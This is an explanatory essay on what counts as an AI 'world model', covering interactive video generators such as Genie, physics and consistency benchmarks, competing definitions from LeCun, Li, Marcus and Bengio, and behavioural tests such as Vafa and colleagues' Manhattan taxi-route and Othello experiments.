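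Staying consistent for two minutes is demanding because errors compound, as in any rollout, and Genie 3 generates 1,440 frames a minute. For 90% of one-minute sessions to be free of lasting mistakes, such as a door moving to another wall, the chance of a mistake would have to be about one in 14,000 per frame. For two-minute sessions, it would have to be half that. Readers can't tell from an upper limit such as "up to two minutes" how often sessions reach it.

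*World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark by the PAN Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, measures this kind of decline. It gives a model a starting scene and several rounds of actions, scores the content and style of each round, and reduces the first round's score according to how far the later rounds depart from it. A separate measure checks whether motion continues smoothly between rounds, and penalises stillness because a frozen picture would otherwise get a perfect score. The team found that errors accumulated over long sequences in every model it tested.

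Some developers now keep part of the simulated world outside the video network. *Code World Model* (2026) uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes programs, to maintain the state of the world as running code. The code produces a coarse visual sketch of each moment, and a video model turns the sketch into realistic images. In a simulated flat built this way, a locked door would stay locked after an hour because a variable in the program records that it is locked.

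Genie 4 also uses Google's language model Gemini, which is separate from the video network. Gangwar reports that Gemini breaks a complex request into steps, monitors the scene and adjusts the steps if the user intervenes. Google research director Tejas Kulkarni expects more of these "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie simulates reality from them, according to Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). These designs make it harder to say which component is the world model. In *Code World Model*, the program determines what happens next and the video model mostly determines how it looks, so a long and consistent session would be poor evidence that the video model had learned how the world works.

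### Does a convincing video show knowledge of physics?

Viewers readily notice when a dog in a generated video runs behind a sofa and comes out without its collar (an example from Scientific American), but they are much less likely to notice a ball that falls slightly too slowly. A realistic video is therefore weak evidence that its generator has learned the laws of motion, and researchers have looked for ways to measure this directly.

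For *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues made their own training videos of balls that moved at constant speed, collided or flew in an arc. They used a simple two-dimensional simulator, so they knew the exact equations behind every frame. They trained video generators of several sizes on up to 3 million clips, gave each generator the first three frames of a new clip, and measured the speed of the balls in the frames it produced.

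In the training clips, the balls moved at speeds of 1 to 4 units. On new clips within that range, the errors were small, and they shrank further with larger models and more data. On clips with slower or faster balls, the errors were about ten times as large, and neither a larger model nor more data helped much. A network that had learned the rule "the ball keeps its speed" would also have been accurate at a speed of 5.

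Further tests suggested that the networks had instead learned to imitate the most similar training examples, with colour counting for more than size, speed or shape. This is a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on familiar cases without capturing what produces them. When the team left a gap in the middle of the range of training speeds, balls that started at speeds in the gap tended to drift towards a speed from the training clips. When each shape had its own colour during training, a ball in the squares' colour could turn into a square.

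Adding variety to the training data helped, although adding more of the same data had not. The team used a puzzle simulator with eight kinds of object, four of which appeared in each scene, giving 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing. When they increased the number of training combinations from 6 to 60, the share of physically implausible videos on the test combinations fell from 67% to 10%. This matters for commercial generators because they learn from far more varied material than a few kinds of bouncing ball, and may seldom meet a situation unlike everything in their training data. The experiment used small networks, so it can't show how well variety works for those generators.

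In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues used a benchmark called Physics-IQ to test the commercial video generators of the time against real events. They filmed 66 scenarios involving solids, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism, each from three angles and in two takes, which makes 396 videos of eight seconds. Each generator received the first three seconds, or a single frame if it could not take video as input, and had to produce the remaining five. The score measured how closely the generated movement matched the real movement in place, time and amount. A score of 100% meant the generated video was as close to the real one as a second take of the same event.

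Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5%, and Sora scored 10.0%. Part of the gap arose because Sora started from a single frame, which can't show how fast anything is moving. VideoPoet scored 20.3% when it also started from a single frame. Sora's videos were still the hardest to tell from real ones. The team showed pairs of real and generated clips to a language model that accepts video, and it picked out Sora's clip only 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Across the systems, the team found no significant link between how real the videos looked and how well the systems predicted what would happen.

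The systems that produced these scores have long since been replaced by their developers. In April 2025, the company Sand AI reported that its generator MAGI-1 scored about 56% when continuing real video, nearly twice VideoPoet's best score. The benchmark is also an imperfect test of understanding, because a generated video can obey the laws of physics and still lose points if an object topples in a different direction than in the real video.

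The most demanding test of newer systems is *Dual Exam* (2026), which covers more than whether objects fall correctly. It gives a generator a fixed series of actions and checks whether each action has the right effect, whether everything else stays as it was, and whether the rules of the scene still hold. Its 400 cases cover eight areas, including driving, household tasks, web pages, games and scientific experiments. Of the 15 systems tested on all of them, GPT-Image-2, which produces still images, scored highest, with 21.7 out of 100. Some models kept the right number of objects but changed unrelated parts of the scene.

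A pilot study for *Dual Exam* shows how such failures affect an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the actions, and the video generator Seedance 2.5 produced what the agent saw next, for up to 20 steps. In one case, the agent had to pack a passport, medicine and a charger into a blue backpack and carry it to the door. Partway through, the backpack turned into a smaller blue pouch, and the agent kept packing. The two systems completed none of the 150 tasks. The generated scenes passed an average of 26.6% of the checks on whether the state of the world was right, from 12.7% in Minecraft to 39.5% in natural ecosystems.

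The zero doesn't measure the generator alone, because agents also fail at many tasks in reliable environments. The consistency scores come from a single automated audit. A generator could also model mechanics well and still lose marks for errors on a web page. But an agent needs things to stay where it left them, and the results suggest that current generators are far from reliable at this over several consecutive actions.

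### The dispute over the word

OpenAI introduced Sora in February 2024 with a report, *Video generation models as world simulators*. OpenAI argued that making such models larger is a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world, but acknowledged that Sora got many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering.

LeCun replied the same month that producing realistic videos from prompts does not show that a system understands the physical world. He argued that a vast number of videos could satisfy a prompt, and the generator needs to produce only one. Far fewer continuations could plausibly follow a real scene, and generating a representative range of them is much harder, especially when they depend on an action.

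The sticking door in the flat illustrates his point. A generator that always showed the door opening would satisfy every viewer who asked for a robot pushing a door. A robot that planned with it would keep pushing a locked door indefinitely, because its model would always predict that the next push would work. To find out whether a generator is suitable for planning, one would have to run it many times from the same frame and count the outcomes. If the true chance of the door opening is 80%, a hundred runs would usually estimate it to within about 8 percentage points.

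Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWorldLib*, exclude text-to-video generators for a related reason. They define a world model as one that builds internal representations from perception, simulates the effects of actions and has long-term memory. They note that many systems fit the usual equations for a world model without serving its purpose, which is to understand a complex world and interact with it. In their view, text-to-video systems lack the "complex perceptual input" this requires, even though making videos demonstrates some understanding of physics. They consider interactive video generation central to the field. Several of them work on the Kling team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, so their definition excludes the kind of product their own employer is best known for.

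Their emphasis on input makes the boundary less stable than it looks. Many video generators now accept images and video as well as text, and the systems in Physics-IQ had to continue from real footage. The *Dual Exam* pilot made a video generator interactive by requesting a new clip after every action. A boundary based on action is easier to apply because it depends on whether a system predicts different futures for different actions.

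Developers of interactive generators count a system as a world model only if it responds to actions. Jeff Hawke's *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)* (2026) reserves the term for systems that learn how the world evolves and predict how it changes given an action. Hawke, writing for Odyssey, which sells access to such a generator, includes the company's own model, Genie and LeCun's JEPA. He classes World Labs' models separately, as "spatial intelligence", because they learn how the world appears and do not respond to actions. Li calls them world models, although she also requires a world model to output the next state when its input includes an action. By that standard, Marble is currently only part of a world model. Other researchers sort the field by function, into renderers, simulators and planners.

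Interaction answers part of LeCun's objection. Genie formally fits the dynamics sense if one treats the history of frames as the state, because it predicts what follows from an action. Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested this by placing SIMA, a DeepMind agent, in worlds generated by Genie 3. They gave SIMA goals and let it send movement commands. Genie did not receive the goals, so it could not simply generate a video of success. DeepMind also hopes to train agents in such worlds.

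But the range of actions is still narrow. In Genie 3, an agent could mostly only move around, while changes such as a new object or a storm came from typed requests rather than the agent's own actions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also list interactions between several independent agents as an open problem, and say that the system can't reproduce real places with full accuracy. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Google has since announced an extension that uses real locations from Street View. The generated scenes could then be checked against the real places.

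*World Reasoning Arena* tested whether generators are good enough for choosing actions. A language model with vision proposed several actions, a world model simulated each one, and the language model picked the action whose result came closest to the goal. Planning improved significantly only when the world model's predictions reflected the actions in a usable way, and visual quality alone was not enough. This supports LeCun's distinction between making videos and predicting for control. However, PAN, which generates video, gave the most balanced results in the benchmark, and this counts against his stronger view that a world model should not be a video generator at all. The team behind the benchmark also built PAN, so it has an interest in that ranking.

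The developers also reply that scale will close the remaining gap. The title of heise online's interview with two members of the Genie team compares the field to language models in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The comparison is reasonable for consistency, because Genie's memory has grown quickly. For physics, the experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that more varied training material will help more than a larger quantity of it. If that also holds for large generators, they will become more reliable as their training covers more of the world, but a user who does something that people rarely film may still see the wrong result.

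## Why the definitions disagree, and attempts to settle one

"World model" has several meanings because researchers in different fields adopted the term for different purposes. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces the current usage to reinforcement learning, where a world model was a learned simulator that an agent could plan with. With the arrival of large generative models, the term widened to include systems that create whole interactive worlds. In World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), Fei-Fei Li complains that the same name now covers a video model that draws beautiful but impossible flames, a language model that improvises a playable game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion correctly.

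### Six points of disagreement

One disagreement is over whether a world model has to predict. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes one camp that values world models for understanding the present and another that values them for foreseeing the future. CNIL, France's data-protection authority, notes the same debate in *From language models to world models*. Two groups dispute the priority of prediction but still use it. The Shanghai team puts understanding first and uses prediction to test and refine it. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, also object to equating understanding with accurate prediction. Their system infers short programs that explain what it observes, but it still predicts by running those programs through a learned transition model.

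Researchers also disagree about whether a world model must include actions. In *A Step Toward World Models*, a survey of robotics, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that NVIDIA defines world models as systems that learn an environment's dynamics and generate video, while others insist that the video must depend on an action. GraphCast, a weather forecaster, is a hard case because it predicts the next state of the global atmosphere from earlier ones, with no action involved. The Shanghai team accepts it as a simulator but not as an "agentic" world model. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, would let a weather emulator qualify fully, because their definition accepts a change to the starting conditions in place of an action.

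Third, the definitions disagree about whether a world model must capture causation. Of the definitions Melanie Mitchell collects in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, one requires only internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world, while another requires them to preserve the environment's causal structure as far as the agent's tasks require. In his interview for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun says that causal structure lets one work backwards from a desired result, such as a patient's recovery, to the intervention that would produce it. Correlations are not enough for this. The robot that watched its housemate avoid locked doors had learned a correct correlation and still overestimated its own chances.

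Some definitions require the model to be a separate part of the system. Zhu points out that this is hard to insist on, because a single network can learn the joint probabilities of actions and results. Suppose a robot in the hall pushes the bedroom door on 60% of its visits and walks to the kitchen on the rest, and the door opens on 80% of pushes. The joint probabilities are:

- push, then bedroom: 0.48
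- push, then still in the hall: 0.12
- walk, then kitchen: 0.40

Addition gives the robot's policy (0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60 for pushing), and division gives the effect of pushing (0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80). The system contains a world model, although no single part of it is that model. Zhu adds that even a policy can be viewed as containing a model implicitly. That is a much weaker claim, because knowing that the robot pushes 60% of the time is not enough to work out the 80%.

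The definitions also disagree about whether a system has to use its model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat use as an additional property that a model may lack. One of the definitions that Mitchell quotes requires use, because the representations must support behaviour. If Othello-GPT had encoded the board but not used that encoding to choose moves, it would have had a world model by the first definition but not by the second.

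Finally, the definitions disagree on whether the "world" has to be physical. The Shanghai team defines world models for the physical world. Chu and colleagues recognise four kinds of world, each with its own laws: physical, digital, social and scientific. A web page, for example, changes according to program code, and a negotiation changes according to beliefs and promises. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a purely physical model is too narrow for safety. A world model meant to block an AI system's harmful actions has to predict how people will react as well as where objects will fall.

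### Renderers, simulators and planners

Li proposes sorting world models by which part of the loop between an agent and its environment they output: observations, states or actions. A renderer outputs observations, usually images for people to look at. A simulator outputs the state, including geometry and physics, in a form other programs can compute with. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs an action. For the bedroom door, a renderer would draw it swinging open, a simulator would give its angle and speed, and a planner would return the command to push.

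This is a practical way to sort products because it shows what to test. Li classes Genie 3 as a renderer, so its worlds mainly have to look right, and they need further checks before anyone trains a robot in them. The distinction may also matter for regulation. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, Li says the three categories need very different rules, and her colleague Russell Wald warns that mistakes by systems that guide robots or vehicles can injure people.

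The scheme has a serious problem as a definition because it counts planners as world models. In the notation of the four-room flat, a simulator corresponds to the transition function P(s' | s, a), and a planner corresponds to a policy. The model-free robot, which keeps a score for each action and predicts nothing, takes in an observation and returns an action, so it would count as a planner and therefore as a world model. Li's own examples of planners include vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot commands, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues note that such models do not explicitly generate future states. If every system that chooses actions has a world model, the necessity premise is trivially true. Chu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the planner outside the world model, which it queries.

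Li's usage has also loosened. In November 2025 she required every world model to predict the next state when given an action. By June 2026 she counted a system that only renders as one of three kinds of world model. She considers simulators the most consequential kind, and describes Marble as her company's first move into simulation because it outputs collision meshes as well as images. Collision meshes are simplified surfaces that a physics engine can use to stop a ball from rolling through a wall. The Shanghai team cautions that such surfaces are not a complete learned model of physical dynamics.

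### Compression

The Shanghai team mainly objects that Li classifies a model's outputs rather than the model itself. The same internal representation could produce images, states or actions, depending on the request, and her scheme doesn't specify what that representation is. Li would accept part of this objection, since she calls her categories "three projections of a single underlying understanding".

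The team defines a world model as a compressed model of how the states of the physical world change, built with finite computing resources. The better someone can predict data, the more they can compress it. Suppose a log records whether the bedroom door opened on each of 1,000 pushes. Storing one bit per push takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows that the door opens 80% of the time can use shorter codes for runs of successes and needs about 722 bits on average. If they could also predict some of the failures, the log would shrink further.

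This is a good reason to deny that a lookup table is a model. The table for noughts and crosses is enormous, but the rules that generate its entries fit into a few lines.

The team means lossy compression, which discards some information. A world model should keep the causal and physical information needed for reasoning and control, and discard changes in lighting, texture and viewpoint. The difficulty is that applying this definition requires already knowing which details matter, such as a lock rather than the wallpaper. Ordinary video compression is also an awkward case, because it produces a compressed description of change in a physical scene. It stores some frames in full and describes others by how patches of the picture have moved. The team could reply that a video file compresses images rather than states, but the definition does not explain how to tell the two apart.

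Taken literally, the restriction to the physical world also excludes every model of a board game, yet the team lists MuZero among its representative systems. When the team considers extending the term to chemistry or small organisations, it adds a stricter rule, reserving the name for systems that maintain an internal representation of state, model how that state changes (including after interventions, where relevant) and generate testable predictions. This rule is more useful than the official definition because it excludes a static 3D scene, can accommodate MuZero and gives experimenters something to check.

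### Levels of capability

Chu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with three levels. A predictor (level 1) forecasts a single step. A simulator (level 2) chains these steps into a rollout that an agent can use to make decisions. An evolver (level 3) revises its own model when its predictions keep failing.

Level 2 requires that rollouts stay usable over many steps, change sensibly when the actions change, and obey the laws of the world in question. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A video generator that produced a coherent walk through the flat regardless of which keys the user pressed would fail the second condition. One that followed every key press but let the user walk through walls would fail the third.

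To illustrate level 3 in the flat, suppose the robot's model includes only which room it is in and a 20% chance that the door sticks, and the door then fails to open ten times in a row. The model gives this a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A level 2 system would keep predicting an 80% chance that the door opens. A level 3 system would diagnose the failure, add a lock to its description of the state, and keep the change if the new model still fits its earlier records. Dyna's updates don't reach level 3 because they change stored results without adding a new kind of fact to the state.

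The levels separate abilities that looser definitions merge, and the conditions are testable in principle. But Chu and colleagues set no general figure for how many steps a rollout must last or how many times it may violate the laws, so two laboratories could still place the same system on different levels. They also maintain that a system will need symbolic representations, such as equations, that it can inspect and modify in order to genuinely revise its model's laws. A neural network that met the three conditions for level 3 without symbols would refute this engineering prediction.

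### Marcus's records and Bengio's theories

Marcus defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of a set of entities in some part of the world. His examples include a database of people and their addresses, a word processor's copy of the user's document, and an ant's running estimate of its own position. For the robot, it could be a list that records the charger's location as "bedroom" and is updated to "kitchen" when the owner moves the charger. Such a list makes no predictions, so Marcus's definition is closest to the state-representation sense, but it also requires the record to last.

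Marcus might reject Othello-GPT under that demand, because the network works out the board from the list of moves and keeps no lasting record that it edits after each one. He might do so even though its encoding of the board is accurate and affects its moves. He also contrasts his definition with the transition function, which he suspects will not be enough for general intelligence, but concedes that almost any model might fit if "state" is read broadly. His definition suits hybrid systems better than neural networks alone. In *Web World Models* (2025), for instance, ordinary code stores the layout and rules of a fictional galaxy, and a language model only writes the descriptions of its planets. The record of the galaxy is explicit and persists even if the language model fails.

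Yoshua Bengio's definition concerns explanations. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts: a world model, which generates causal theories that could explain the data and weighs them by probability, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. In symbols:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)
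P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The first line describes the world model and the second the inference machine. Suppose the robot doesn't know why the door sticks. One theory is that it sticks at random on a fifth of pushes. A more complicated theory is that it always sticks in the rain and never otherwise. The robot gives these theories prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. It pushes three times in dry weather and the door opens each time. This had a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 under the random theory and 1 under the rain theory, so their new probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33. Then it starts to rain. Using only the more probable theory, the robot would predict that the door opens with probability 0.8. Averaging over both theories gives 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0 = 0.54. Bengio wants this caution because an overconfident prediction about a dangerous action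 could be disastrous.

Bengio separates the part that describes how a world works from the part that answers questions about it, because describing a world can be much easier. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, while playing Go well takes a large neural network. By this standard, language models are not model-based, since they learn to answer directly without separating out theories of cause and effect. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called the core building block a "predictor", a neural network that gives the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. If one network does both jobs, outsiders will find it harder to verify that it contains theories.

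Unlike most of the other proposals, the Scientist AI proposal does not need an agent. The system has no goals and outputs only probabilities. Chu and colleagues, by contrast, measure a world model's value by the decisions it enables.

### Andreas's ladder

Jacob Andreas, from whom Li, Viégas and Wattenberg took the term "map", ranks models by the questions they can help someone answer. Mitchell explains his ranking with the solar system:

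- A lookup table contains fixed answers to a fixed list of questions.
- A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow.
- An orrery, with its moving planets, can show tomorrow's positions.
- A simulator that includes gravity can also answer questions about changed conditions, such as what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun became 5% heavier.

Under Newton's laws, the answer to the last question is that the year would shorten to about 332 days if the change were sudden. Turning an orrery's crank could never reveal this, because its gears reproduce the planets' motions but not the force that causes them.

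A world model in the state-representation sense must be at least a map. In the dynamics sense, it must be something like an orrery, or a simulator if it has to handle interventions nobody has tried. In 2025, Mitchell compared language models' knowledge of geography to a map, and their ability to follow who does what in a story to something closer to an orrery. She knew of little evidence that they had detailed causal simulators.

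Andreas also asks how much work the user of a model has to do. A map is useless to someone who can't read it, and Mitchell notes that nobody understands well what acts as the reader inside a brain or a network. Overly powerful probes raise the same question of how much work the reader is doing.

The ranking does not suit every system. MuZero can estimate how a move will change its chances of winning, which no map can do, but it may be unable to answer questions a map can answer about details that don't affect the result. Neither ranks clearly above the other, so a list of the questions a model can answer is more informative than its rank.

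### Six systems under three definitions

| System | Predicts what actions do (dynamics) | Encodes the present state (state representation) | Produces a world to watch or act in (generated environment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for noughts and crosses | Contested | No | Contested |
| Bicycle suspension | No | Contested | No |
| Othello-GPT | Contested | Yes | No |
| MuZero | Yes, for what affects the result | Contested | No |
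| Interactive video generator | Contested | Contested | Yes |
| Large language model | Contested | Contested | Contested |

The lookup table makes no errors, so anyone who denies that it is a world model in the dynamics sense would have to add a condition to the definition, such as compression or the ability to handle cases the table has not stored. A person could also play the game using the table if it were connected to a screen. Whether it would then be a generated environment depends on whether a game with only nine squares counts as a world.

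A bicycle's suspension absorbs bumps without forecasting them, but the compression of its spring indicates the current load. If the spring shortens by 1 mm for every 100 newtons, a compression of 8 mm means a load of 800 newtons. The compression encodes the load in the loosest sense, but it fails the "learned" condition because it is just a multiple of the load, which is the input.

Othello-GPT plainly encodes the board, but it is uncertain whether it also models the game's dynamics, because it may need a researcher and a probe to predict the result of a move.

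The disputed point for MuZero is whether it encodes the state. MuZero receives the board as input, so finding the board in its hidden state would show little. It also estimates who is likely to win, which is much less obvious from the position. That estimate could count as a learned encoding, but not an emergent one, because DeepMind trained the program to produce it.

An interactive video generator such as Genie has the form of a dynamics model. The dispute is about whether its predictions are accurate enough, and sensitive enough to unusual actions, for it to count as one. It is also unsettled whether the generator encodes the world internally. If a room looks the same when the user returns, the network may represent the room, or it may retrieve the relevant parts of old frames. Li holds that renderers have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure, but a network could still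 represent some of that structure implicitly. Showing this would require examining its internal activity.

All three cells are contested for language models. On dynamics, Zhu argues that text often describes an action and then its consequence, so a network can learn what actions do by learning to continue such text. Bengio and colleagues answer that the network predicts words and has no separate causal model. On encoding, probes have recovered the coordinates of places, but Marcus, in *muddles about models*, replies that a correlation with location is no substitute for a map, and that no competent person would put dozens of cities in the Atlantic. His objection is fair against the claim that the networks contain an accurate map, but has less force against the claim that they encode rough positions. On generated environments, a language model can run a text adventure in which the player opens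 doors and picks up lamps. *From Masks to Worlds* counts text-based worlds as interactive environments, but most companies that sell world models mean environments one can see.

### Does the disagreement do harm?

Loose terms are common in research, and many are harmless. In reinforcement learning, "world model" has a fairly stable meaning, and a paper that specifies its environment, actions and prediction error is clear whatever it calls its system. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues deliberately do not settle on a definition and survey systems by capability, including some whose makers never called them world models.

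The differing definitions cause problems when researchers in one field use results from another. A computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves an agent's performance. Chu and colleagues warn that papers can therefore report strong progress that nobody can compare. The mismatch is greatest when people cite a realistic video as evidence that machines are learning to plan.

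Claims that no evidence could disprove are a bigger problem for the argument about general intelligence. Zhu's definition covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. That scope is reasonable for an introduction to the field, but it includes almost every capable system. If someone claims that all general agents need a world model, and a critic builds a general agent without a predictor, the defender can answer that the agent's policy contains a model implicitly. Sceptics can similarly respond to evidence that a language model encodes some state of affairs by saying that a real world model must also be causal, persistent or physical. Either side can avoid this by stating what counts as a world model before it sees the evidence.

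Researchers may not need to agree on what a world model is to compare systems. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) scores world models on eight capabilities taken from physics engines, game engines and the environments used in reinforcement learning. This test suits only systems meant to replace a simulator, though. Othello-GPT would do badly on it, but that would not be evidence against the representation of the board that researchers found in its internal activity.

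## Telling a world model from a collection of shortcuts by behaviour

Probing a network for a world model requires access to its internal activity, which outsiders seldom have for the leading chatbots. Behaviour is easier to observe, but a collection of shortcuts can behave just like a world model in most situations. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find situations in which they would behave differently.

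### Why good prediction is weak evidence

The simplest test is to count how often a system's predictions are right, but this can reveal little about whether it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if someone has already got four in a row. A move is legal if the column has room left. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a predictor that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

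It does so well because columns are rarely full. A column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs and is full only at 1,000, so the share of states in which none of the seven columns is full is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%. The test is stricter in Othello, where most squares are illegal at any moment, but even there different boards can allow the same moves.

Vafa and colleagues consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They prove that a system generates exactly the sequences the rules allow if, after every possible history, it accepts every legal next move and no illegal one. But a system can be almost perfect on single moves and still be far from having learned the rules.

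Two different states may allow the same moves for a long time. Suppose a column holds 1,000 discs, and column 1 contains 997 on one board and 998 on another, with the other columns empty on both. Two more discs fit into column 1 on either board, but a third fits only on the first. A test that looks only one move ahead therefore can't show whether the system has registered the difference. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, it takes at least four moves to tell two boards apart, and many much longer sequences of moves are legal on both.

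### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the system gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, which is 1% in their main experiments. They then use two measures.

The compression score measures how often a system accepts the same continuations after different histories that reach the same state. For example, dropping a disc in column 1 and then one in column 2 fills the columns to the same heights as doing it in the opposite order, so the system should accept the same continuations after both.

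The distinction test compares two histories that lead to different states, where some continuations are legal after the first history but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the system accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the system accepts only after the first history that are in fact legal only after the first.

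A system needs to do well on both compression and distinction. The Connect-4 predictor accepts everything after every history, so it has perfect compression but a distinction recall of zero. A system that stored every history separately, even when some led to the same state, could have high distinction recall but poor compression.

### A street map of Manhattan

To try these measures on a real place, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides from public records and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Then they trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next direction without giving them the map.

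One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million "noisy" routes, and a third from 91 million random walks through the city. The noisy routes were the shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic.

All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activity at least 91% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The networks did worse on the new measures and on a test with detours. In the detour test, each direction had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. The researchers made sure that a way to the destination always remained.

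| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes without detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes average about 38 directions, so a 1% chance of a detour at each direction puts at least one detour into roughly a third of them. About a third of the routes also failed at that rate, which suggests that the network seldom recovered from a single detour. A driver with a map would recover by planning a new route from the new corner.

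The low distinction recall of the two shortest-route networks is weaker evidence against a world model than their compression scores. A legal turn that leads away from the destination never appears on a shortest route, so even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give it almost no probability and score lower for rejecting it. This doesn't explain the compression scores. The shortest route from a given corner to a given destination is the same however the taxi reached that corner, yet the networks usually accepted different continuations depending on how it got there.

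Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when it could not draw a route on real ones. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

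Yet the same network still reached its destination 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns, so an incoherent map can evidently work well for navigation. The network's success rate dropped to 51% when they replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

Training data mattered in Othello too. Othello-GPT did well on compression and distinction when trained on random games and badly on both when trained on championship games, although the two versions had looked similar in earlier tests. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on them, the version trained on random games kept playing legally and the other failed immediately. Good players avoid most of the positions a network could learn the rules from, just as drivers who take efficient routes avoid most of the turns it could learn the map from.

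### The inductive bias probe

Compression and distinction measure how a finished system does its usual task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how a system learns a new task. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can infer a great deal from a few measurements, so a network that has learned those laws should also do well with little data. A learning system's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to infer from little data. Every learning system has one, because a few examples always fit many rules.

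The procedure, which they call an inductive bias probe, has five steps:

1. Postulate a world model, meaning a rule that assigns a state to every input. For the four-room flat, an input could be a list of moves and the state could be the room where the robot ends up.
2. Invent a task whose answer depends only on the state. For example, toss a coin for each room and label every list of moves 0 or 1 according to the room it leads to.
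3. Train a copy of the network on a small number of labelled examples, then record its answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat this many times, with new coin tosses and a fresh copy each time.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of inputs across all the repetitions.

If two lists of moves lead to the kitchen, the network should give them the same answer every time. If one leads to the kitchen and the other to the study, the answers should match only as often as the coins do. With m(x) for the network's answer to input x after the extra training, and φ(x) for the state, the two raw scores are:

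respecting state = probability that m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′)
distinguishing state = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect result. Neither score depends on whether an answer is correct, because the examples may not include every room and nobody could deduce the missing coin tosses.

They ran 100 repetitions with 100 examples each on several kinds of network. One test used a world almost as simple as the flat, with five positions in a line and the options of moving left, moving right or staying put. Every network's top prediction for the next move was always legal, but a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, scored just 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

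Part of the explanation is that the three middle positions allow the same moves, so a network only has to distinguish the left end, the right end and the middle to predict legal moves. The networks did distinguish less between positions with the same legal moves than between other positions. In Othello, too, a network trained to draw the board often drew a wrong one with exactly the right legal moves.

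The Othello results also show that a network can score poorly and still have learned something useful. The transformer trained on Othello games scored no better than an untrained copy on respecting state (0.70 and 0.71), and worse on distinguishing state. But when both learned to judge which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Nanda and his colleagues had also found an accurate representation of the board in the activity of such a network. A network can evidently encode the board without relying on that encoding when it learns something new from a hundred examples.

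### Planets and nonsensical forces

The best-known use of the probe concerns planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between two masses that weakens with the square of their distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, has also learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position of every planet. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new systems.

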